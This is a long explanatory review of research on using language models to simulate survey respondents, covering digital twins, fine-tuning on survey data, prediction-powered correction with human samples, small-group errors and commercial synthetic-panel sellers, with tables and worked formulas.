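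The amount of training text is part of the problem. English speakers have written a great deal about American voters, while Czech makes up a small fraction of a typical model's training text. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) compared simulations of Americans, Germans and Chinese people. GPT did best in the United States, an English-speaking two-party democracy, and worse with several parties or under authoritarian rule. Its simulated Chinese opinions were close to random guessing. Because the questions also differed between countries, the comparison cannot separate the effects of language, political system and topic. In every setting, opinions were harder to simulate than votes, so a good election forecast is weak evidence that a model can estimate the same voters' policy views.

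Demographics predict votes less well in some countries than in others. The Czech party ANO has such mixed supporters that political cynicism predicts its vote better than the usual demographic traits do. In Taiwan, demographics were almost useless for predicting political attitudes. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after the January 2024 election. It gave three open models each person's demographic profile and answers to 28 questions, and had them predict that person's answers to 14 others.

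| Method | Individual answers correct |
|---|---|
| Always choose the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics alone | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 52.1% |
| Random forest trained on other respondents | 58.3% |

A random forest is a conventional statistical model that combines many decision trees. It was trained on about 960 other respondents, whereas the language models received no training on the survey. Qwen's 52 percent is respectable given that difference, but it is only 5.5 points better than predicting the most common answer for everyone, even though the prompt contained 28 of the person's own answers. The prompt also listed how the whole population had answered each question, which a pollster would not know for a new question.

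Accuracy depended heavily on the topic. The language models averaged 67 percent on which party would do most to improve welfare, where the answer follows from party loyalty. They averaged only 23 percent on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China, the central division in its politics. The random forest got 56 percent on that question. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge on such a sensitive topic. But hedging toward the middle of the scale should make answers less varied, and the answers from gpt-oss and Qwen varied more than people's. Those two models may instead have placed each party's supporters too far toward the ends of the scale. Either way, if a model had learned about party loyalty mostly from other countries, that knowledge would have been of little use here, because the question has no American or European equivalent.

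In Singapore, Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 samples came moderately close to average opinions but poorly reproduced which opinions tend to go together. They mapped the answers to 8 questions about immigration and 19 about ethics, placing two answers close together if the same people tended to choose both. The map of simulated opinion bore little resemblance to the map of real opinion. They also cite work by Tan and colleagues in which simulations of Singaporeans were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

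## Adding personal information or training on survey answers

Most of the personas described so far contain four to thirty facts, and two people who share all of them can still disagree about almost anything. Researchers have tried to address this by giving the model far more information about each person, having it invent a life story for each synthetic respondent, or training it further on real survey answers.

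### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built digital twins of 1,052 Americans. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script by sociologists and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered people's life stories and their views on subjects such as race and policing. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, and the model received a participant's whole transcript each time it answered a question as that person.

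The twins and the participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey. The participants took the survey again two weeks later and repeated 81.25 percent of their earlier answers. The twins matched 68.85 percent. Park and colleagues combined the two figures:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin matches / share the person repeats

If a person repeats 80 percent of their own answers and the twin matches 68 percent, normalised accuracy is 0.85. The study's average was also 0.85, even though its twins missed 31 percent of the answers. The score can exceed 1. Suppose someone with a mild preference says "yes" four times out of five and "no" otherwise. Two of this person's answers will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always says "yes" will match 80 percent and score 1.18.

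Random guessing would have scored about 0.33, and twins given only a person's age, gender, race and ideology scored 0.71. The interview therefore added 0.14, or about 11 more correct answers in every 100. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-matched and worst-matched ideological groups from 12.4 percentage points to 7.9, and the gap between racial groups from 3.3 to 2.1.

The 2024 version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* concluded that interviews were better raw material than surveys. For a subset of 100 participants, twins built from questionnaire answers and economic games scored 0.76, while interview twins scored 0.79 even after the researchers had deleted 80 percent of the transcript. The April 2026 revision, retitled *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, no longer supports that conclusion. Twins built from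 interviews now reach 83 percent of people's own consistency, compared with 82 percent for surveys, 86 percent for both together, and 74 percent for demographics alone. This helps pollsters, because a questionnaire is much cheaper than a two-hour interview, but it also means that the gain from knowing more about someone levels off early.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park compares the twin to a good friend or a therapist guessing how someone would answer. Michael Bernstein, another member of the team, told Scientific American that a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person (*I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*). For *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed knowledge workers about how they work and had their twins judge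 ideas for new AI products. The twins' judgments had a similar distribution to the workers', but individual twins did not match the person they were based on.

### The Columbia mega-study

In the largest test of digital twins, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues, mainly from Columbia University, ran 19 studies with 1,784 people. The paper later appeared in *Science Advances*, according to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026). It seems to be the study behind Gupta's Science News article, *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026).

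All the participants had already contributed to Twin-2K-500, a public dataset with the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. An earlier study had used the dataset to build twins with an accuracy of 72 percent, or 88 percent of people's own consistency, but had not compared them with simpler personas. For the mega-study, the participants and their twins answered new questions on subjects such as politics, privacy, hiring algorithms and misinformation, 164 outcomes in all. Accuracy here is

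accuracy = 1 − average distance between twin and person / length of the scale

so answering 6 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The model was GPT-4.1.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

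A model that knew nothing about the person achieved nearly all of the improvement over random answers. Using the 500 answers was not significantly more accurate than using 14 demographic facts, though it did raise the correlation. This can happen because accuracy depends on how close each prediction is to the person's answer, while correlation depends on whether the predictions track differences between people. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both say 3, while full twins might say 3 and 5. The full twins put the two people in the right order, but both sets of twins are one point off for each person. A correlation of 0.2 is also weak, since it accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

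The full twins answered more like a demographic stereotype than like the people they were modelled on. On scales normalised to run from 0 to 1, their answers differed on average by 0.13 from the demographic twins' answers and by 0.25 from the real people's. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answers differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate with the accuracy of surveying about ten people.

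Other errors had a consistent direction. The twins' answers described people as fairer and more trustworthy than the participants' answers did, and expressed more willingness to pay taxes for health care and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly, so a pollster who relied on them would overestimate how many people understand a policy. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, and correlations were lower on political questions than on most others.

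Changing the model did not help. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and several temperatures, and the best correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0. A summary one-tenth as long as the full set of answers did about as well.

The gap between an average correlation of 0.20 and a normalised accuracy of 0.85 comes partly from how the two teams calculate. Park and colleagues report correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues correlate across people for each question. Suppose nearly everyone rates free school meals 9 out of 10 and a tax on bread 1 out of 10. A twin that answers 9 and 1 for everybody correlates almost perfectly with each person across the questions but cannot tell any two people apart. Knowing how people generally answer also raises accuracy on the General Social Survey, as the score of 0.71 for four demographic facts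 implies. The questions differ too. Researchers have published results from the General Social Survey for half a century, whereas many of the Columbia questions were new. Twins reproduced a classic experiment on people's tendency to accept a default option but failed on a new version of it, as one would expect if the model had read about the classic one.

Peng and colleagues' correlation is the relevant measure for a pollster who wants to know which voters hold an opinion. Pew's digital twins also did badly for some groups, and Pew's results are closer to Peng and colleagues' than to Park's. Any digital twin is based on a person's past answers, so it misses later changes of mind.

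### Verasight's strongest synthetic poll

Few pollsters have 500 survey answers from each person they want to simulate. In a Verasight report from June 2026, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best synthetic poll they could without such data. Verasight sells human surveys, which compete with synthetic ones, but the report describes the effort as a deliberate attempt to make the strongest case for synthetic polling.

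Morris and colleagues started with 1,000 profiles of real adults from a large census survey and added the income, racial mix and 2020 vote of each person's local area. They then trained statistical models on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each profile's party, ideology, 2024 vote, financial situation and main source of news. GPT-5.4 reasoned through each profile and gave a probability for every answer to 16 questions. The prompt included how often real people say "don't know", from 2 to 5 percent on presidential approval to as much as 35 percent on obscure policies. They call the results digital twins, although each one combines a real person's demographics with estimated politics.

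The average topline error was 6.6 points. The error was 2.1 points on Trump approval and 1.8 on the congressional vote, about as close as a second human poll of 1,000 people would come. It was 11.0 points on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, and 10.1 on willingness to vote for a third party. It was 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela, which took place after the model's training cutoff.

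| Group | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

Errors by race, age and education were mostly smaller than errors by party, at between about 7 and 10 points. This is odd because models usually handle party better than other traits. Simulated Democrats were not far enough left and simulated Republicans not far enough right, so both parties were too close to an even split. The model did not have this problem with Black voters, young people or graduates, which Morris and colleagues call paradoxical.

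Part of the error among partisans may come from the profiles rather than from GPT-5.4. Separate models estimated each person's party, ideology and past vote from demographics and location. In a neighborhood where half the people are Democrats who voted for Harris and half are Republicans who voted for Trump, drawing party and vote separately would make half of the simulated Democrats Trump voters. A language model that follows those profiles will produce a divided party. Results by race and age would be less affected, because every estimate starts from the person's real race and age. The sample profile in the report is a "very liberal" independent who did not vote in 2024, which is possible but unusual. If this explanation is right, a pollster could reduce the error by copying all the political traits together from one real respondent.

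Few changes improved the results. Making the model reason step by step before answering lowered the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. A smaller version of GPT-5.4 did about as well as the full one, and combining GPT with Claude or using ten times as many synthetic respondents changed almost nothing. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the model treated the briefing as an instruction and gave nearly every synthetic respondent the same opinion. Asking the model to estimate the national figure for each answer, then moving the whole sample halfway toward that estimate, did help, especially on recent events. But the result is partly a forecast of the national figure, with the synthetic respondents adjusted to fit it.

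The 15,000 interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel. A pollster could reuse them for many synthetic polls, at least until people's politics changed.

### Invented life stories

A pollster can also get detailed personas without interviewing anyone, by using a method called Anthology, in which a language model writes the life stories. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) put questions from the same sociologists' interview script to a base model, which invents a person as it answers. A second, instruction-tuned model removes transcripts that contradict themselves or lapse into computer code. The researchers then ask each invented person about age, party and other traits, and match every human participant in a study to the invented person with the most similar demographics.

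Moon and colleagues use base models because instruction tuning trains a model to write in a single, helpful voice. The tuned versions of several models typically had 50 to 100 percent higher perplexity on human Reddit posts than the base versions did. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model chooses among, so higher perplexity means the model predicts human writing less well. They also cite Li and colleagues, who found that personas written by tuned models rarely mention hardship or bad experiences.

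In an earlier study of what partisans wrongly believe about each other, Kang and colleagues found that longer backstories gave more accurate answers. The 2026 study turned to behavior. In the dictator game, a player divides a sum of money with a stranger. In the trust game, the player sends money that triples on the way, and the stranger decides how much to return. People are more generous to members of their own party, and the researchers measured this partisan gap as

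gap = average amount given to own party − average amount given to the other party

The human gaps for Democrats and Republicans in four experiments ranged from 0.65 to 2.46 units of money. The table shows how far the simulated gaps were from the human gaps on average, calculated from the published results.

| Persona | Mistral-Small | Mixtral 8x22B | Qwen-2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of questions and answers | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
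| Short biography, "I am" | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Short biography, "You are" | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Invented life story | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Life stories cut the error by about half or more for all three models, but the prompts also stated the year of the original experiment and kept reminding the model of its persona's identity and party. In the 2015 trust game, Mistral's simulated players hardly favored their own party without these additions (a gap of 0.04), but with them the gap was 0.94, close to the 0.93 for people. The reminders push the model toward partisanship, and the researchers were comparing their settings with human results they already had, so predicting the results of an experiment that nobody has yet run would be a better test.

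The amounts were also less accurate than the gaps. In the 2014 dictator game, real Republicans gave 3.21 to other Republicans and 2.56 to Democrats, while Mistral's simulated Republicans gave 3.95 and 3.38. The simulated bias was about right, but the amounts were too high for both parties. Because a synthetic player has no money to lose, the games only test whether a model can predict behavior, though most studies of synthetic opinion don't test even that.

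Moon and colleagues used the simulation to examine why the partisan gap among human players grew from 0.67 to 2.40 between the 2014 and 2019 dictator games. The researchers who ran the 2019 game suspected that Americans had become more hostile to the other party, but the two experiments also differed in their instructions and recruitment. When Moon and colleagues simulated every combination, changing the instructions widened the gap by 1.18, while changing the year widened it by only 0.40. The later instructions ended with a bolded reminder of the other player's party. No human data exist for the mixed combinations, so the larger effect of the instructions is a hypothesis, which researchers could test by giving both sets of instructions to people today.

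Life stories do not solve the problem of small groups. Fewer of the invented people resemble members of a minority, so the matches are worse. Moon and colleagues expect larger errors for marginalized and politically unusual people, but they tested only American partisans.

### Training on survey answers

Interviews and life stories change only the model's input, while fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Training on the answer distributions of real groups works like pretraining in that it moves the model's probabilities toward the share of each group that gave each answer. Training on human ratings instead moves them toward a single answer.

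Choi and colleagues describe two 2025 studies of this approach, both of which concern distributions of answers rather than individuals' answers. Cao and colleagues trained models so that their first-token probabilities matched the answers of whole countries in the World Values Survey and Pew's polls, and the models improved on questions and countries left out of the training. Huang and colleagues trained a model on how answers shift from one subgroup to another, which cut the human data needed by 53 to 69 percent.

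Choi and colleagues tested what a pollster could do with a small pilot survey. They used the answers of 74 people in the South Korean COVID-19 survey, 5 percent of the total, to try to reproduce those of the other 1,392. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's existing numbers and trains a small set of additional ones. One version wrote out its rating of each claim as text. The other used a small added classifier to choose among the four ratings and "have not seen it". The scores below concern people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. They measure how well the model matches the human links between this ability and twelve traits (1 is perfect), how far the model's distribution of the ability is from the real one (in scale points), and how well the model ranks individuals on it.

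| Method | Links to traits | Distribution error | Individual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Persona and five pilot respondents | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, written answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, with classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

(The two methods without fine-tuning rated one claim at a time.)

The classifier version had the best score in every column, but only its lead in distribution error is clearly larger than chance would explain. Training on the same 74 people made the other fine-tuned model worse than no training on all three measures. Each result comes from one training run on one pilot, so another 74 people might have produced a different ranking.

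The test also covered new people but not new questions, because the pilot and the test used the same 36 claims. The gains were weaker inside political groups. The individual correlation was 0.37 overall but 0.29 among independents, 0.22 among liberals and 0.17 among conservatives. Some of the overall figure probably came from distinguishing the three groups, which is easier than distinguishing one conservative from another. Among conservatives, the score for links to traits fell from 0.85 to 0.40, and the margin of error was wide enough that the true value could be close to zero. A pilot of 74 people would have included only about 11 conservatives, so the groups that a pollster most needs help with also supply the least training data.

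The Columbia study is a harder test because its questions were new. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, but the result did not beat the ordinary model at its best setting. They also tried Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to predict human behavior. It did worse than GPT, perhaps because the underlying Llama model was weaker. Training on surveys can improve national distributions even for unfamiliar questions, but there is little sign so far that it helps a model predict how individuals will answer them. Morris and colleagues add that for a question about a new event, the training data would have to include a survey about that event, and a pollster who has run that survey no longer needs the simulation.

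### Reading real people instead of inventing them

A language model can also help pollsters by reading what real people have written, rather than answering survey questions itself. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, Cerina and Duch (2026) sampled social media accounts that had recently posted about Trump or Biden before the 2020 election. A model filled in a kind of questionnaire for each account, estimating the owner's demographic traits and vote. Human raters who looked at the same accounts tended to agree with the model.

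People who post about politics are far from a random sample of voters. Cerina and Duch therefore used multilevel regression and poststratification to adjust for the mix of people in each state, and added a term to correct for the bias that remained in their badly skewed online sample. Their estimates of the state results were about as accurate as those of polling aggregators such as FiveThirtyEight. Polls underestimated Trump's support that year, so this is a respectable but undemanding standard. We also can't tell from one past election how well the bias correction would work in the next.

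The model may misjudge someone's age or mistake a joke for a declaration of support, but a human rater can check its judgment against the same posts. Nobody can check the answer of the woman in Ohio this way. New posts can also show changes of opinion after the training cutoff, but only among people who post. The weighting relies on the assumption that a 60-year-old woman who argues about Trump online votes like women of her age and state who never mention him.

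## Correcting synthetic answers with human ones

Richer personas and training on survey answers are both meant to make the model more like the people it simulates. Rectification instead leaves the model unchanged, measures its bias by asking some real people the same question, and subtracts that bias from the synthetic result. Surveying people costs money, but generating more synthetic answers cannot replace it.

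### Why a larger synthetic sample does not help

Suppose 51 percent of adults support a policy, but a model's answers would average 60 percent over an endless number of runs. The typical error of a synthetic sample of size *n* is

typical error = √( bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* )

where *p* is the model's own long-run average. With 100 synthetic answers the error is 10.2 points, and with 10,000 it is 9.0. It stays at 9.0 however many more the pollster generates, because a larger sample shrinks only the second term. A perfectly random sample of people has no bias term, so 31 people would do as well as the 10,000 synthetic respondents. The large sample is also more misleading than the small one. The usual formula gives 100 synthetic answers a range of about 50 to 70 percent, which includes the truth, and gives 10,000 a range of 59 to 61, which does not.

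Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, turned this problem into a measure of quality. For each of a set of questions that people have already answered, they build a confidence interval from the first *k* synthetic answers and check whether it contains the human average. The intervals narrow as *k* grows, until too many of them miss. The largest *k* that avoids this, divided by a factor they use to widen the intervals, is roughly the number of people the model is worth. On 385 opinion questions from Pew, GPT-4o did best of eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, and was worth about 58 people. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of 13 points on an evenly split question. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils' right and wrong answers, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer.

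A model can label most individuals correctly and still produce biased estimates, because its errors may be related to the trait under study. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly. A regression on those labels was still off by roughly 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

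### The basic correction

The standard method of rectification is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. A pollster needs a large file of people's traits, such as census records, and a much smaller random sample of people to interview. The model answers the question as every person in the file and also as every person in the sample. Then

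corrected estimate = synthetic average in the file + average of (human answer − synthetic answer) in the sample

Suppose the model predicts 60 percent support in the file. Among 400 people in the sample, it predicts 61 percent support, but 52 percent of them express support when surveyed. The model overestimates support in the sample by 9 points, so the corrected estimate for the file is 60 − 9 = 51 percent.

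The 400 people's answers alone would have given an estimate of 52 percent. The one-point reduction comes from the difference between the model's two figures, 61 and 60, which suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too many of the kinds of people who support the policy. The model affects the estimate only through this difference, so if it had put support 20 points higher everywhere, at 80 and 81 percent, the estimate would still be 80 + (52 − 81) = 51. For the same reason, the correction is unbiased. The model's expected answer is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the human average.

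Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to medians and regression coefficients. They note that its formula for averages is an old one that survey statisticians call the difference estimator. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), an independent check, found that the method's confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should, while an earlier method's intervals do so only under very strong assumptions.

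The method requires several assumptions about the data, though none about the model's accuracy. The file and the sample must represent the same population, after weighting if necessary, and must record traits in the same way. The pollster must use the same version of the model, under the same conditions, for both. The model must not have been trained on data from the people in the sample. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, add that the correction does not remove nonresponse bias that the survey's weights have missed. If Trump voters who distrust pollsters refuse to be interviewed, the corrected estimate will underrepresent them much as an ordinary poll does.

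### How much the model adds

In the basic formula the model counts fully, which can do more harm than good. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a weight, λ, that moves the estimate between the ordinary human average and the full correction:

corrected estimate = human average + λ × (synthetic average in the file − synthetic average in the sample)

When λ is 0 the pollster ignores the model, and when λ is 1 this is the basic formula. If *Y* is a person's answer, *f* the model's answer for that person, and the file is so large that its own sampling error hardly matters, the variance of the estimate is

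[Var(*Y*) − 2λ Cov(*Y*, *f*) + λ² Var(*f*)] / *n*

This is lowest at λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*)/Var(*f*), where it equals Var(*Y*)(1 − *r*²)/*n* and *r* is the correlation between human and synthetic answers. An ordinary poll has a variance of Var(*Y*)/*n*, so the corrected one is as precise as an ordinary poll with

effective sample size = *n* / (1 − *r*²)

people.

| Correlation *r* | 400 people count as | 20 people count as |
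|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 417 | 21 |
| 0.35 | 456 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 533 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 784 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 | 105 |

If *r* is 0.5, the margin of error for the 400 people falls from 4.9 points to 4.2. The best weight λ is then about 0.5, which makes the estimate 51.5 percent instead of 51. Without the weight, there would be almost no gain. When human and synthetic answers vary equally, the basic formula has a variance of 2(1 − *r*)Var(*Y*)/*n*, which is lower than an ordinary poll's only if *r* is above 0.5.

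Few models reach that level on new questions. At the Columbia digital twins' average of 0.20, 400 interviews gain the equivalent of 17 more.

### What the correction has achieved so far

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed combining human subjects with model predictions in this way as a standard research design, and showed how to choose the cheapest mix for a given precision. Hullman and colleagues, who include Broska, report that adding 100,000 synthetic decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, so it took about 80 synthetic decisions to replace one human decision.

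Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction with only 100 human answers to each of three questions: how many calories people had eaten in a day, whether they live better than their parents did, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used four small models from 2024 or earlier and several methods of producing the synthetic answers. Depending on the method, the uncorrected estimates were off by 35 to 86 percent of the true average, and correction with a tuned weight reduced the error to 3 to 5 percent.

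That fall in bias doesn't show that the correction improves on surveying the 100 people alone, because the plain average of 100 randomly chosen people is also unbiased. Compared with using only those people's answers, the correction increased the effective sample size by between 1 and 7 percent on average, and by 14 percent in the best case, for calories. The tuned weights on the synthetic answers averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the estimates relied mostly on the people. Fixing the weight at 1 reduced the effective sample size by about a third or more.

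The largest test is Wei and Zhu's, from November 2026. They took 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from a 2017 government survey. For each survey, they used more than 3 million census survey records as the large file. They compared language models with conventional statistical models trained on earlier waves of the same surveys or on part of the current one.

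| Predictor | Gain, opinion questions | Gain, health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, earlier waves | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Conventional model, current wave | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The gains are increases in effective sample size when estimating averages, and they were usually smaller for regression coefficients. On opinion questions, using the best language model was equivalent to adding about 100 people to a survey of 3,544. One reason the gain was small is that personas could include only facts in the census file, such as age, race, education and occupation, and the file doesn't record party. A pollster with a large, reliable file that did record party might do better.

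Language models were more competitive with conventional models when there were few human answers to train on. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.44. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and needed about 1,000 to reach 0.46. Wei and Zhu therefore see a use for language models on new questions, before anyone has collected enough answers to train a better model.

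Stronger models should raise these figures, but only up to a limit, because people's own answers are inconsistent. Suppose the answers people give today correlate at 0.6 with those they give to the same question two weeks later. A model that perfectly predicted everyone's settled opinion would then reach an *r*² of about 0.6, and 400 people would give as precise an estimate as 1,000 would without the model. That would be a large gain, but the estimate would still be far less precise than the millions of synthetic answers behind it might suggest.

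### Where to use the human answers

A pollster with a limited number of human answers can use each one to train the model or to correct its output, but not both. Choi and colleagues showed why with their 74-person pilot on COVID-19 claims. A model that has memorised the pilot answers makes no errors on them, so the measured bias is zero and the correction changes nothing. One of their fine-tuned models rated false claims at 1.57 on a four-point scale, and the correction moved this only to 1.58, although the true average was 2.04.

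For models not trained on the pilot, the effect depended on how accurate they already were. The correction moved the worst model's estimate for false claims from 1.77 to 2.12, much nearer the truth, but moved one of the best from 2.02 to 2.11, further from it. All four prompting methods ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, probably because the correction pulled them toward the average of the same 74 people, which was itself slightly off. A pollster can't tell from 74 answers whether a model is nearly perfect and should be left uncorrected.

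Krsteski and colleagues tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between training and correction, using the calorie question. The error was smallest when 200 went to training and 800 to correction. Using most of them for training produced larger but very uncertain gains in precision, and more bias. Another option is to train on most of the sample, correct with the rest, and rotate until every person's answers have been used for both. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found this more precise and more stable than setting aside half of the human answers for training.

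In a survey with many questions, a pollster must also decide how many people should answer each one, since a model may be informative about some questions and useless for others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, define a question's rectification difficulty, *A*, as the variance that remains after the best correction. If every answer costs the same and every question matters equally, the number of people who answer a question should be proportional to √*A*. Take two evenly split yes-or-no questions, each with a variance of 0.25. If the model's answers have a correlation with people's answers of 0.8 on the first question and 0 on the second, *A* is 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so √*A* is 0.3 and 0.5. A pollster with 800 answers to collect should put the first question to 300 people and the second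 to 500.

A new question's difficulty is unknown until people answer it, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a program to predict it from the wording, using old surveys with both human and synthetic answers. They tested this on the Columbia team's Twin-2K-500 data and on the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. With equal numbers of people per question, the correction alone reduced the average squared error by 3.6 and 1.5 percent, respectively. Also reallocating people among questions brought the reductions to 11.4 and 10.5 percent. A wrong prediction of difficulty wastes some interviews but does not bias the result.

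Most of the benefit therefore came from moving respondents between questions. Some of it may have little to do with language models, because opinion is more divided on some questions than on others, and statisticians have allocated samples by variance since the 1930s. On 40 of the 133 election questions, the best weight for the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was zero. It often predicted the same answer for nearly everyone on polarised subjects such as vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza.

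### Small groups

Pollsters most want extra precision for small groups, but the correction helps least there. If a poll includes 20 Jewish respondents and *r* is 0.5, the correction makes their answers as precise as those of about 27 respondents, and the margin of error falls from 22 points to 19. The correlation may also be lower within a group than across the population, as Choi and colleagues found among conservatives. With the correlation of 0.17 in that group, 20 respondents would be equivalent to fewer than 21.

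Estimating the model's bias on the whole sample and subtracting it from every group can make a group's figure worse. Suppose the model overstates support by 12 points among the 90 percent of people in a majority and understates it by 18 points among the other 10 percent. Its average bias is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 18 = 9 points. Subtracting 9 points everywhere makes the topline exactly right and leaves the majority's figure only 3 points too high, but the minority's figure is now 27 points too low. Errors in opposite directions occurred in Verasight's first test of Trump approval.

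Krsteski and colleagues saw a milder version of this in the calorie data. A correction based on everyone's answers reduced the error for six of the seven groups they report. For men it fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent, but for women it rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. To correct the bias in a group's synthetic answers, a pollster needs enough human answers from that group to measure it. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that there is no universal minimum, because the number depends on the group, the weights and how much the answers vary, among other things.

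### Whether it is worth the trouble

Rectification is the only use of synthetic answers that gives valid estimates no matter how biased the model is. If the model is useless, a well-tuned weight on its answers falls to about zero, leaving the pollster with an ordinary poll. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric analysis, likewise concludes from theory that simulated subjects can amplify human ones but should not fully replace them. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) extend the approach to experiments. Their estimates of a treatment's effect remain unbiased even in small samples, and they have released free software for the method.

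However, "unbiased" describes the average over many possible samples, so any single corrected poll can still be wrong. The correction changes only the estimate and leaves the synthetic answers as biased as before. A campaign therefore cannot trust the same synthetic voters' replies to follow-up questions. The pollster also still has to wait for people to answer after a war or a scandal.

Like Cummins, Hullman and colleagues doubt that the simulation is worth adding once researchers have enough human answers to check it. Adding it to a single poll is often not worthwhile. If 1,000 interviews cost $20,000, a gain of 2.8 percent is worth $560, which is unlikely to cover the cost of matching the poll to a census file and checking the result. The simulation makes more financial sense for a large public survey, where interviews are expensive and every researcher who uses the data could use the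 same predictions. Even there, Wei and Zhu's results favour a conventional model whenever past answers to the question exist.

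## Synthetic and fabricated answers in published polling

A pollster who corrects synthetic answers with human ones knows which answers came from people, but news readers know only if the pollster tells them. Four practices produce the same kind of percentage, but they differ in where the answers come from and what the publisher tells readers.

| Practice | Where the answers come from | What the publisher tells readers |
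|---|---|---|
| Disclosed simulation | A model | That a model produced them |
| Simulation presented as a poll | A model | That people answered, at least in the headline |
| Automated answers in a human survey | People and some software | That people answered, which the pollster believes |
| Invented data | Whoever made up the figures | That people answered |

Accuracy does not distinguish these practices from honest polling. A fabricator who copies the polling average and changes each figure slightly could come closer to an election result than an honest pollster with 400 interviews. But only the honest poll adds information that nobody had before.

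### Companies that sell simulated publics

In April 2026, Silver Bulletin described what the main sellers say they do. Aaru, a start-up recently valued at $1 billion, gives each simulated person a set of demographic traits and the news they would probably read. Its co-founder Cameron Fink predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election. By 2026, the clients Aaru talked about most were businesses such as EY and McDonald's. Electric Twin starts from data its customers already hold. Its co-founder Ben Warner gives the example of using a lot of data on 5,000 people to predict how they would answer another question. The company averages several predictions for each synthetic respondent, made with different models and prompts. The established survey companies Qualtrics and Ipsos are also developing synthetic panels.

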